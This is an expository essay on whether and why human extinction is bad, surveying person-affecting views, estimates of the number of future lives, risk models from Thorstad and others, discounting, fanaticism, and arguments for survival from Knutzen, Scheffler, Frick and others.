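Suppose a government uses up the world's resources, and people in 2200 have lives worth 10 units. If it had conserved the resources, different people would have existed, with lives worth 50. The people in 2200 are not worse off, because they would never have existed under the other policy. On a strict person-affecting view, then, the government did nothing bad by leaving them poor. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Most people find the result unacceptable, but if we reject it, we have to accept that an outcome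 can be worse without being worse for anyone. We then can't defend the equivalence view merely by saying that extinction isn't worse for the people who never exist.

The defender can retreat to a weaker position, on which it matters how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be, but not how many there are. A world with 10 billion happy people in 2200 is then better than one with 10 billion different, poorer people, but no better than one with nobody. Thomas calls views that require us to improve future lives in this way "wide", and views on which the benefit to a different set of people does not count "narrow".

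Another choice is whether it is permissible to create happy people when doing so makes existing people worse off. On a "hard" view, it is not. If Adam's wellbeing would fall from 10 units to 9 so that Eve, Cain and Abel could all have good lives, we ought to leave him at 10. On a "soft" view, either option is permissible. Thomas thinks the combination of wide and hard is probably the most popular.

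### Extinction as a risk

According to Thomas, earlier theories of the Asymmetry hardly addressed choices with uncertain outcomes. He proposes three principles that reduce any risky choice to choices without risk.

If three principles are all correct, a theory's verdicts in cases without risk settle its verdicts in every risky case. A coin toss that determines what happens to Adam under each of two policies can illustrate them. Under the first principle, it doesn't matter whether a given pair of results for him, one under each policy, comes with heads or with tails, as long as its probability is the same. Under the second, it doesn't matter whether a given pair of results goes to Adam or to Eve. Under the third, nothing changes if we add more people with exactly the same interests.

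Thomas then applies them to a wide, hard view. To compare two policies, we add up three things:

- the difference in wellbeing for people who will exist either way
- the difference in wellbeing for future people whose identities depend on the choice, counting only as many as there will be under both policies
- the wellbeing of any extra people that one of the policies creates, but only if their lives would be bad

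When there is risk, we use expected numbers of people and expected wellbeing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an asteroid will kill everyone, and that each person alive now would have, on average, 25 more units of wellbeing if they survived. Deflecting the asteroid would give each of them an expected gain of 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 units. They ought to deflect it if doing so would lower each person's wellbeing by less than that. If it would lower it by more, they ought not to, even if trillions of people would have had happy lives afterwards. On the total view, those later lives would almost certainly justify the loss.

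The theory can also favour extinction if the future looks bad enough. Suppose that having descendants would not affect the people alive now, and that there is a 90% chance the descendants' lives would be worth 10 units each and a 10% chance they would be worth −20. The expected value of a life is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so people may have children but don't have to. If the bad lives would instead be worth −100, the expected value falls to −1, and people ought to let humanity end.

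People who accept the Asymmetry still have reason to care about the distant future. Thomas notes that many views of this kind require sacrifices now to improve future people's lives, and that a great many support reducing the number and severity of bad lives. On his example theory, replacing 10 billion lives worth 40 units each with 10 billion different lives worth 50 each is a gain of 100 billion units, but allowing another 10 billion people to have lives worth 50 each adds no value.

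This combination makes the ranking of options circular, as the next example shows. The two generations are the same size, and the children are the same people in both options where they exist. The numbers are wellbeing per person.

| Option | People alive now | Their children |
|---|---|---|
| Have no children | 10 | – |
| Have children and use up resources | 11 | 5 |
| Have children and save resources | 9 | 50 |

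Using up resources is better than having no children, because the people alive now are better off and their children's lives are good. Saving resources is better than using them up, because the children gain far more than their parents lose. But having no children is better than saving resources, because the people alive now would lose a unit for the sake of extra people who don't count. So whichever option they choose, they ought to have chosen another.

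Thomas recognises that the Asymmetry probably leads to circles of this general kind. He suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, because majority preferences can also be circular. For example, most voters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some philosophers will accept that solution, while others will see the circle as a sign that extra happy lives should have counted.

On the total view, there is no circle, because the three options are worth 10, 16 and 59. But the total view also implies that a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, would make a better world than ten billion people with lives worth 50 units each. The first world has a total of a trillion units, and the second has 500 billion. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many people find it at least as strange as the circle. Handfield notes that theories that avoid it tend to have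 absurd implications of their own.

### If everyone became infertile

One morning, everyone on Earth becomes permanently infertile. Nobody falls ill, and everyone lives a long, happy life. About a century later, the last person dies peacefully.

On the total view, this is a catastrophe, because all the good lives that would have followed are missing. If there would have been 10^16 of them, a figure Thomas uses, the deaths of 8.3 billion people would add less than a millionth to the loss. The happy infertility would be almost as bad as the war that kills everyone, and much worse than the 99% war if the survivors of that war were likely to recover. A further-loss theorist who finds this hard to believe can give less weight to people who never exist, but then the absence of humans matters less.

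On the equivalence view, human extinction without early deaths or grief would not be bad, and a single murder would be worse. This is also hard to believe, and defenders can only reply that we are probably imagining the grief that extinction would really cause, even though the case rules it out. The best-known story of this kind is an unhappy one. In P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, which Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* discusses, humanity is dying out after more than 25 years without a birth.

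Lenman would understand people's dismay at the news, but from an impersonal standpoint he would see no obvious reason to regret that humanity ended with their generation rather than a later one. Neither of the two reasons Finneron-Burns accepts applies as long as everyone really is happy. But if someone had caused the infertility by poisoning the water, people who had wanted children could object even if they later enjoyed their lives.

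On Thomas's wide, hard theory, people would be allowed, but not obliged, to use a cure that made no one alive worse off. If the cure made everyone alive slightly less happy and gave them nothing in return, they ought to refuse it. On a soft view, they could either use it or refuse it.

The answer also depends on what it means to live a happy life. A scientist might enjoy every day of her work on a disease that will take two centuries to cure, although nobody will be left to finish the research or benefit from it. If a good life is one that feels good, she has lost nothing. Handfield thinks people can be worse off when their projects fail after their deaths. On that view, the infertility has harmed her. An equivalence theorist can count that harm as part of the way humanity ends, and so conclude that this extinction is bad without giving any weight to the people who will never be born.

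## How the size of the loss is calculated

On the total view, the happy infertility and the war that kills everyone are almost equally bad because they prevent the same future lives. Calculating the size of that loss requires an estimate of how many people would have lived.

### Estimates of future lives

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) made an early estimate in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article on nuclear winter. Some people had argued that a war that killed everyone would be only about ten times as bad as one that killed several hundred million. Sagan replied that this ignored everyone who would have lived later. He assumed a constant population, lifetimes of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he considered typical of a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 such lifetimes, so with nearly five billion people alive at a time, about 500 trillion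 people would live in that period. Sagan therefore thought the stakes were a million times greater for extinction than for the smaller war.

Any estimate of the loss multiplies the number of centuries humanity lasts by the number of people who live in each. Greaves and MacAskill use six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. A scenario that includes digital minds, which are conscious beings that run on computers, allows for far more lives because they might use less energy than humans and live in more kinds of places.

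| Scenario | Duration | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1 million years | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion years | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10^34 | 10^45 |

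If humans last only about as long as a typical mammal species, as in the first row, the total is 100 trillion people, about 12,000 times as many as are alive today. In the rows with digital minds, nearly all the lives belong to successors, who might exist even if every human had died.

Some estimates are higher. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* cites estimates by Bostrom and Newberry that range from 10^13 to 10^55 expected lives.

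Bostrom has long argued that anyone who holds the total view should care a great deal about settling space. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he pointed out that stars are burning without supporting anyone, so every year of delay in reaching them loses a huge number of possible lives. He concluded that this is a stronger reason to be careful than to hurry, because a delay loses only a tiny part of the future and extinction loses all of it. The economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite Ord's calculation that the expansion of the universe makes one five-billionth of the reachable part unreachable each year. At that rate, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as setting out 50 million years sooner.

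### Turning a small chance into a large number

Nobody knows which scenario is right, so people who make these estimates usually work with the expected number of future lives. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. With ten billion people in each of the ten million centuries, that future would contain 10^17 people. Multiplying by 0.001 gives 10^14, or 100 trillion, expected future lives, even if we count no lives from other possible futures.

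The expected number of future lives depends much more on long futures than on short ones. A 50% chance that humanity dies out almost at once only halves the number. But if we expect 10^14 lives and then decide there is a 1% chance of a future with 10^18, the expected number becomes about a hundred times as large.

Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. They also test their argument on a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14, and the choice of estimate can reverse their conclusion. They estimate that finding the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres wide would cost up to $1.2 billion. Each $100 of that spending would add an average of 300,000 future lives on the main estimate, 0.3 on the low one and 0.00003 on the restricted one. Spending $100 on mosquito nets saves about 0.025 lives from malaria,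 so the asteroid search does far more good than the nets on the first two estimates and about 800 times less on the third.

### If the risk stays the same

Even a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years requires an extinction risk below about 1 in 1.4 million per century, assuming the risk is the same in every century. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If extinction risk were that high in every century, humanity would have about one chance in 80 million of lasting 10,000 years.

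Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines what follows with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth 1, each century has the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future, *E*, is the sum of these chances:

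*E* = (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …

If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, then surviving this century gains humanity one century of value and leaves it with the same prospects as before, worth *E*. So *E* = (1 − *r*)(1 + *E*), which gives *E* = (1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of one in six per century, the future is worth 5 centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

At the higher risk, immediate extinction would therefore mean losing five centuries of future lives on the total view. With ten billion lives in each century, that is 50 billion lives, about six times the number of people who would die. The lost future would still be a greater loss than the deaths, but not thousands or millions of times greater.

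Suppose someone could remove all of this century's risk without affecting later centuries. Humanity would be certain to gain this century's value and would then have the usual prospects, so the future would be worth 1 + *E* instead of *E*. The gain is one century's value, whatever *r* is. The value of the future rises from 5 to 6 if the risk is one in six, and from 999 to 1,000 if it is 0.1%. A higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect afterwards, and these effects cancel exactly.

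Halving the risk is worth 50 years, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A cut of a fixed size does less good when the starting risk is higher. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 50 years if it starts at 0.2%, but only six months if it starts at 20%.

Many people who work on preventing extinction believe that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. In his model, an action that removes a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of a century of human life. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is about ten months of one person's life, and many ordinary charities can do better.

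The model leaves out the possibility that future centuries will be worth more than this one. The table shows how much value we gain by removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries worth as much as this one, depending on how value grows. Under linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as this one, under quadratic growth 100 times, and under cubic growth 1,000 times.

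| Growth in value | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is much smaller when the risk is high. Cubic growth would describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions, as in Tarsney's model. Thorstad warns that the expansion would have to begin soon, because a civilisation facing a 20% risk each century probably won't last long enough to benefit from expanding later.

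Reducing the risk would also be worth more if an action today could lower it in every later century. If every century has the same value and a 20% risk, permanently cutting that risk by one tenth is worth only about 0.56 centuries, while cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45. Thorstad doubts that anyone could achieve the larger cut, because institutions founded now would have to keep working for as long as humanity lasts.

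### If the risk falls

The gain from removing this century's risk is much larger if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 1 in 10,000 in every century afterwards. If humanity survives, this century counts as 1 and the future after it is worth an expected 9,999, for a total of 10,000 centuries. The chance of surviving this century is 5/6, so the expected total is 5/6 × 10,000, or about 8,333. Removing this century's risk raises it to 10,000, a gain of about 1,667 centuries instead of one.

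Sagan called such a dangerous period a time of perils. Its length matters because saving humanity this century achieves little if humanity will probably die out in the next few centuries. The next table keeps the same two levels of risk and varies how long the high risk lasts.

| Centuries of high risk | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,667 centuries |
| 5 | 804 |
| 10 | 324 |
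| 20 | 53 |
| 50 | 1.2 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only a weekend, she should do whatever she can to survive. If it will last a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time she has left.

It is unclear why the risk would fall so far. Ord puts the risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so for the total risk to be at that level, dangers that people create would have to add almost nothing. Weapons and machines will probably also become more powerful, which on its own would raise the risk.

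The risk might fall if humanity becomes wiser. Sagan and Ord both thought the danger came from power growing faster than wisdom, and Ord suggests that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to justify expecting such a large fall in risk. He argues that a world government would have only about twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and only about six times as many as India or China. But this may underestimate the effect of unity, because a world without rival armies might have no risk of nuclear war, however many people its government represented.

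In a more detailed argument, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner says that as people become richer, they gain less from buying more things and have more to lose if they die, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk rises as people consume more and falls as they produce more safety. Under certain conditions, a society that makes the best use of its resources drives the risk towards zero and has a reasonable chance of surviving for billions of years.

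Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that risk will fall, but he doubts that it applies to the dangers that worry people most. Engineered diseases and hostile AI result more from new technology than from high consumption, and safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Governments may also spend too little, because each country pays the full cost of its own efforts while the whole world shares the benefit.

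Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, which are a small part of the risk. It would do less against a hostile AI or an engineered disease that could travel to Mars. Settlements around distant stars would be safer because they might have years of warning, but building them would take many centuries, and the bottom row of the table shows little left to gain.

Advanced AI might also end the danger, perhaps by putting the world under the control of a single system able to prevent other catastrophes. Thorstad mentions this possibility but sets it aside. The omission is important because many people who think the risk is high this century think so because of AI, and some of them expect AI to make later centuries safer if humanity survives its arrival.

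Other critics say that Thorstad neglects uncertainty about which model is right. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post written in response to his work, prefers Tarsney's approach of averaging over many possible levels of future risk. If we average over a 10% chance of the fall in the example and a 90% chance of constant risk, removing this century's risk gains 0.1 × 1,667 + 0.9 × 1, or about 168 centuries. With only a 1% chance of the fall, the gain is still about 18 centuries. Thorstad's doubts about each argument would therefore show that prevention has modest value only if they made a fall in risk very unlikely.

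### When smaller disasters may matter as much

In a 2025 book chapter, Alexandrie and Eden accept that the future may be vast and good, and that a missing life is a loss no matter when it would have been lived. But they challenge the belief that humanity would recover from any disaster short of extinction. If it would not, a smaller disaster could also remove a large part of the future.

For each disaster, they take the two scales from the first section and divide the percentage of all current and future lives lost by the percentage of living people killed. They call the result the long-term value ratio. For extinction, the ratio is 100% / 100% = 1. If a disaster kills half of humanity and the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to 0. If the population stays at half the size it would have had, the ratio is 1.

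A ratio of 1 means that an extra dollar spent on preventing the smaller disaster does as much long-run good as one spent on preventing extinction, not that the two are equally bad. This interpretation assumes that governments already divide their money in the best way for people now alive, so another dollar would do those people equal good whichever danger it reduced. A donor who also cares about later generations should then give to reducing the danger with the highest ratio.

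Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and a higher income, so people have larger families until the population reaches its old limit. In this model, preventing extinction does more long-run good than preventing smaller losses of life. But a lasting increase in resources would also raise the population permanently. Protecting farmland from permanent destruction, for instance, could have a ratio of 1.

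If social norms determine family size, the population never recovers from a disaster. Survivors who think two children is the right number will have two whether the world contains eight billion people or four billion. After a disaster that kills half of humanity, the population can still grow, but it will always be half as large as it would have been, so disasters of every size have a ratio of 1.

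Economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker developed a model that adds the effect of wages. When a disaster kills workers but leaves factories and farms intact, labour becomes scarce and wages rise, as they seem to have done after the Black Death. People can afford more children, but each hour spent raising them costs more in lost pay. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers from disasters that kill less than about 13% of people, but falls further after larger ones. The ratio peaks at just under 2.4, for a disaster that kills roughly 35%. Alexandrie and Eden treat this only as evidence that some smaller dangers could deserve a higher priority than extinction, because the numbers depend heavily on the model's settings.

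The most general result concerns disasters that destroy property as well as lives. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all factories, machines and buildings. Each survivor has as much equipment as before, so wages and wealth per person stay the same. If these determine family size, survivors will have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population will remain at half of what it would otherwise have been, so the ratio is again 1.

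The same reasoning suggests that saving lives today is a very effective way to increase the number of future people. Saving a life with mosquito nets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's productive wealth costs another $40,000. If population and wealth grow in proportion, one extra person makes every later generation larger by one part in eight billion. With 10^24 future lives, each $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion people, over a thousand times as many as Greaves and MacAskill estimate for preventing pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this figure literally.

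That warning is justified because the calculation assumes that the same pattern of births will continue for as long as humanity lasts, although birth rates have changed enormously in the past two centuries. It also uses a figure of 10^24 lives, which is reasonable only if humanity is likely to settle space or create digital minds. In such a future, available energy or land might limit the population again, as in the Malthusian model, where a small early gain in population disappears. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge in a note that such futures may be unlikely but could still dominate the result because they contain so many lives. In a later summary, they say that the usual argument for putting extinction first requires only a partial recovery from smaller disasters, so it could hold even if the Malthusian model is not exactly right.

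The assumption about governments is also doubtful. Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes. If governments spend too little on extinction risks even for the sake of people alive now, an extra dollar spent on reducing those risks does more good than the ratio implies.

Spending also rarely reduces the risk of disasters of just one size. A system that detects new diseases early makes mild epidemics, terrible ones and extinction all less likely. Its real ratio is an average over all of them, and so is the ratio for a programme aimed specifically at extinction. This probably makes the two programmes more alike, but it doesn't show which is better.

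### Discounting

These calculations give a life the same weight whenever it is lived. Economists often give less weight to later benefits. This makes sense for money, since people expect to be richer later and an extra pound helps a rich person less. Greaves and colleagues argue that suffering and happiness should not count for less because they come later. If you could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, with no other consequences, they think it is clear that you should save the two.

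Discounting future benefits because humanity may not survive to enjoy them is less controversial than discounting them simply for being later, and the simple model already includes a discount for survival. A risk of one in six per century is equivalent to a discount of about 0.18% a year, so a benefit in a thousand years keeps about 16% of its weight. With a discount of 1% a year simply for being later, it would keep less than 0.05%. Thorstad suggests that people who want to give the far future less weight could rely on extinction risk without claiming that later happiness matters less in itself.

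This discount can also affect how willing people are to plan ahead. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the risk that one person dies with the risk that everyone does. To someone who cares only about herself, the two risks are equally good reasons to enjoy things now. Someone who cares just as much about her descendants can largely ignore her own risk of death, because her children may enjoy what she saves, but extinction would leave no descendants to enjoy it. In a family that stays the same size, the discount rate is therefore the risk of extinction.

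If people raise their estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 1%, a benefit in a hundred years falls from about 90% of its full weight to 37%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take extinction seriously become less patient, which gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. They offer this as one explanation for why governments spend so little on prevention.

The conclusion is convincing for long-term investments in general, such as planting forests, but less so for preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner calculate discount rates without modelling the decision to reduce the risk. In Thorstad's model, removing all of a century's risk is worth one century however high the risk is. Greater danger weakens the reason to act only when the action cuts the risk by a fixed amount. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for cases where people believe that a measure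 will lower the risk. That exception could cover most serious proposals, since people seldom support a safety measure that they expect to fail.

The effect on behaviour may also be small. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. Adding one percentage point for extinction risk would hardly change that rate.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

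Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or fund a project with one chance in 10^20 of allowing 10^36 people to live. The project's expected value is 10^16 lives, ten billion times that of the certain option, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any certain but ordinary benefit. Tarsney concludes that the case for putting the far future first may depend either on accepting such gambles or on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious.

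The estimates of future lives already contain similar gambles. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System is enough to produce their low estimate of 10^18 lives. Only 10^14 lives are expected on Earth, so ignoring that chance would shrink the estimate by a factor of about ten thousand.

They reply that the chance of settling space is probably not tiny. They ask whether readers would be as surprised to learn that civilisation had spread to many solar systems as they would be to win the lottery. They know of no scientific obstacle to settling space. If the chance is several percent, the large estimates no longer depend on fanaticism, though they still depend on how long such a civilisation would last.

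The calculation also depends on how likely an action is to make a difference. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $100 spent on NASA's past search for asteroids lowered the chance of extinction by about 5 in 10^16. Like one vote in a national election, $100 is unlikely to make a difference because it is such a small part of a large effort. That doesn't seem a good reason for everyone to stop voting, or for a government to ignore a serious risk. But for large asteroids, even the combined effort reduces the chance of extinction only slightly.

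A large possible benefit adds much to an action's expected value only if its probability doesn't shrink too quickly. If saving ten times as many lives is always a hundred times less likely, the larger possibilities add less and less. Thorstad thinks the probability shrinks too quickly for most actions, because few have a large effect that lasts. In one of his examples, an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance that it saves more than 50 lives is below one in a million, and the chance that it saves trillions is too small to matter. He accepts that the search for asteroids may be an exception, since an asteroid that kills everyone would have a permanent effect.

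Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, perhaps one in a trillion. But the threshold seems arbitrary, and many risks below it can add up to a risk well above it. Defenders of fanaticism add a more general argument. Most people would choose a 99% chance of saving ten million lives over saving one million for certain. They would probably also accept a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred million, and so on. If each step lowers the chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of lives saved by ten, the chance falls below one in 10^20 after about 4,600 steps. Anyone who still prefers saving one million for certain must say which step was a mistake, or accept that a series of improvements can lead to something worse.

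## Reasons for survival that do not depend on the number of future lives

People who distrust calculations involving 10^24 future lives, or who think that adding happy people doesn't make the world better, may still want humanity to survive. Several philosophers have tried to justify that wish with reasons that would be about as strong in a world of ten million people as in one of ten billion. They disagree about how long humanity would have to last and whether successors could take its place.

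### Unfinished projects

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because human history had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were not yet complete. He denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, and he regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to show that other people have reason to share it. His argument is roughly this:

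1. Humanity has started some projects that have a goal, so people can complete them or at least make progress.
2. For some of these projects, reaching the goal would be valuable whether or not it made anyone better off.
3. If humanity died out soon, nobody would reach it.
4. So there is a reason to want humanity to last until it has got as far as it can.

Knutzen distinguishes progress-value, the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal, from perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going. The main example of progress-value is science, whose goal is a systematic understanding of nature. Art has no comparable goal. After seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." More art might be good, but it would not bring anyone closer to finishing art. Happiness is similar, since people could never complete it.

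He does not think justice is a reason to continue the species. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but it isn't a reason to have descendants, because people who never exist cannot go hungry. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to have them.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Knutzen thinks that discovering a single theory of all physical forces would make humanity's future more meaningful even if scientific progress did nothing for anyone's wellbeing. But he also considers people forming a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, although nobody is there to see it and nobody in the chain benefits. Forming the chain would be pointless, and science might seem equally pointless if it benefited no one. He replies that science aims at something of real value and gives meaning to the lives of those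 who take part. That does distinguish science from the lights, but it relies partly on a benefit to the people involved, and the premise was supposed to hold without one. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, would not accept that the argument shows extinction is wrong, because her contractualism excludes the loss of civilisation as a reason.

On Knutzen's argument, humanity needs to last only as long as its projects do. Suppose it could either complete its scientific work and die out after 10,000 years, or make no further progress and die out after a million years, with the same population size and equally happy people in both cases. On the total view, the longer future would be a hundred times as good, while Knutzen's argument favours the shorter one. Once no worthwhile projects remained, his argument would give no reason to avoid extinction. Knutzen admits that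 it would be very implausible as a complete account of why extinction is bad, so he offers it as one reason among several.

He compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which early runners share in a victory they don't live to see. Artificial successors could finish the race only if they belonged to the team. Machines that humans built and taught might belong, but aliens who made the same discoveries presumably would not. The machines would also have to understand nature, not merely predict it.

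### Why people now need people later

Climate activists often say that future generations have a right to inherit a sustainable world. *Why should we care if humans die out?* (Sinclair, 2020) points out that it is surprisingly difficult to explain why. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler avoids that difficulty by starting with people who are already alive. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life but that an asteroid will destroy Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they do, even though the asteroid would not shorten their own lives.

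Scheffler's argument has two main premises. The first is that many activities are worthwhile partly because other people will benefit from them or carry them on. This is obvious for research on a disease that will take two centuries to cure, but Scheffler thinks it is also true of many other activities, including creative work and taking part in a tradition. The second is that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. If both are true, people who value such things have a reason to want humanity to outlive them, whatever they think about the happiness of people not yet born.

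The argument is weaker for pleasures that don't depend on the future, such as a meal with friends. It also relies on a prediction about how people would react, and people might despair without good reason. Cholbi thinks Scheffler's conclusion probably has wide appeal but does not require the outlook on value that Scheffler bases it on.

No single person needs humanity to last a billion years. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart, which is funny because that day is too distant to affect his homework. A medical researcher might need two more centuries of people, and a monk who hopes his order will continue might want two thousand years. But each later generation would have the same reason to want another after it, so this argument gives no date after which humanity may end. Scheffler wants the chain of generations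 to continue indefinitely.

Successors could meet the concern behind Scheffler's argument if they kept up what people now value. Knutzen observes that the argument supports preservation and counts against too much change. Conscious machines that continued our research and sang our songs might therefore be better successors than biological descendants who had forgotten both. But the machines would be little comfort to somebody who cared mainly about her own family.

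### Humanity as something worth preserving

Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) treats humanity more like a great painting or a natural wonder. His argument, in outline, is:

1. Humanity is valuable for its own sake, or in his terms has "final value".
2. The right response to something with final value includes a disposition to help it survive.
3. Humanity can survive only if new people keep replacing those who die.
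4. So we have a reason to make sure that there are future generations.

We can have a reason to protect an old cathedral without having a reason to build as many cathedrals as possible. In the same way, we can have a reason to continue humanity without having a reason to make it larger. Frick does not have to claim that creating people benefits them, or that the universe would have been missing something if humans had never evolved.

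The second premise is less obvious for humanity than for a painting. Protecting a painting usually means preventing damage to it, whereas protecting humanity means creating billions of people, each with a life that may go badly. Some valuable things also don't need to last as long as possible. A symphony would not be better if it never ended, and an admirer of humanity could think the same about human history. Frick would have to explain why humanity, unlike a symphony, should last as long as possible.

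On Frick's argument, humanity's value gives people a reason to preserve it for as long as it can flourish, so it never reaches a point where it has survived long enough. Whether successors could take humanity's place depends on what has the value. If humanity itself does, better successors could not replace it, just as a better picture could not replace the *Mona Lisa*, although a species that gradually evolved from ours might count as a later form of humanity. If humans are valuable because they can reason, create and understand, beings with the same abilities might be just as worth preserving.

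### Obligations to past people

Kaczmarek and Beard conclude that ending humanity would wrong the earlier generations who made sacrifices for posterity. Their argument has two premises. The first is that these sacrifices are worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. The second is that we wrong the people who made them if we let their efforts come to nothing.

One problem is that people have also made great sacrifices for causes that we rightly abandoned. Soldiers died to extend empires, and nobody now owes it to them to restore those empires. Past sacrifices therefore seem to create a duty only when the cause is still worth pursuing, but the argument was meant to establish whether humanity's survival is. Kaczmarek and Beard can reply that past sacrifices add to whatever other reasons we have to ensure humanity's survival. Knutzen doubts that such backward-looking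 reasons can explain why extinction would be bad.

How long humanity must survive depends on what past people hoped to achieve. A woman who went hungry so that her grandchildren could eat needed humanity to last only two more generations. Someone who gave up her life for the long-term future of the species wanted it to last far longer. People who make sacrifices today also create new obligations for those who follow.

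The same hopes determine whether nonhuman successors would be an adequate substitute for humans. A distant descendant who belonged to a new species would still be part of the hungry woman's posterity. Machines are a harder case, because she probably never thought about them and might have been appalled by the idea. A scientist who wanted knowledge to grow might not have minded if machines replaced humans.

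### Rational activity

Owen Clifton of Queen's University begins *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025) with an objection to the total view. Most of us think it would matter terribly if extinction prevented a utopia, but not if it prevented a dystopia. The total view can't explain this, because a dystopia may contain more happiness overall. For example, a dystopia of 100 billion people whose lives are worth 2 units each has a total of 200 billion units, while a utopia of one billion people at 90 units each has only 90 billion. The total view therefore implies that postponing extinction would be more than twice as important if the dystopia lay ahead.

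A defender of the total view can say that the people in this dystopia, by assumption, have lives worth living. If we picture them as wretched, we should assign their welfare a negative value. But Clifton's objection doesn't require wretched lives, only a dystopia large enough for small amounts of happiness to add up to more than the utopia's total.

Clifton then examines a possible replacement, the view that extinction is bad because rational activity would stop. It implies that humanity should last as long as possible, and that any successors that could reason would do as well as humans. Clifton rejects this view because it has worse versions of the total view's problems. Critics of the total view say that we have reason to make existing people happy, but not to create happy people. Clifton argues that we likewise have reason to make existing people rational, for example by teaching a child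 to think, but not to create rational people.

The dystopia is a problem here too. Its people's misery can make that future bad on the total view, but they could still spend their days designing weapons, informing on neighbours and planning escapes, all of which take reasoning. With a hundred times as many people as the utopia, the dystopia might contain far more rational activity in total.

### When the added value conflicts with welfare

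Scheffler, Frick, and Kaczmarek and Beard all want future people to live well, so they must weigh humanity's survival against the quality of people's lives. Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that they have no good way to do this. He calls their positions "additional value views" because they count another kind of value besides people's welfare. He prefers the welfare aggregation view, which holds that only the welfare of future people makes humanity's future good.

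His example involves an indefinite number of people, but 1,000 are enough to show how it works. Each life is either barely worth living, at +1, or barely not worth living, at −1. The alternative is a peaceful extinction worth 0. Survival is better than extinction if all 1,000 lives are good, and worse if all are bad. Suppose we start with 1,000 good lives and change them into bad ones, one at a time. On the welfare aggregation view, survival stops being better when 500 lives are good and 500 are bad.

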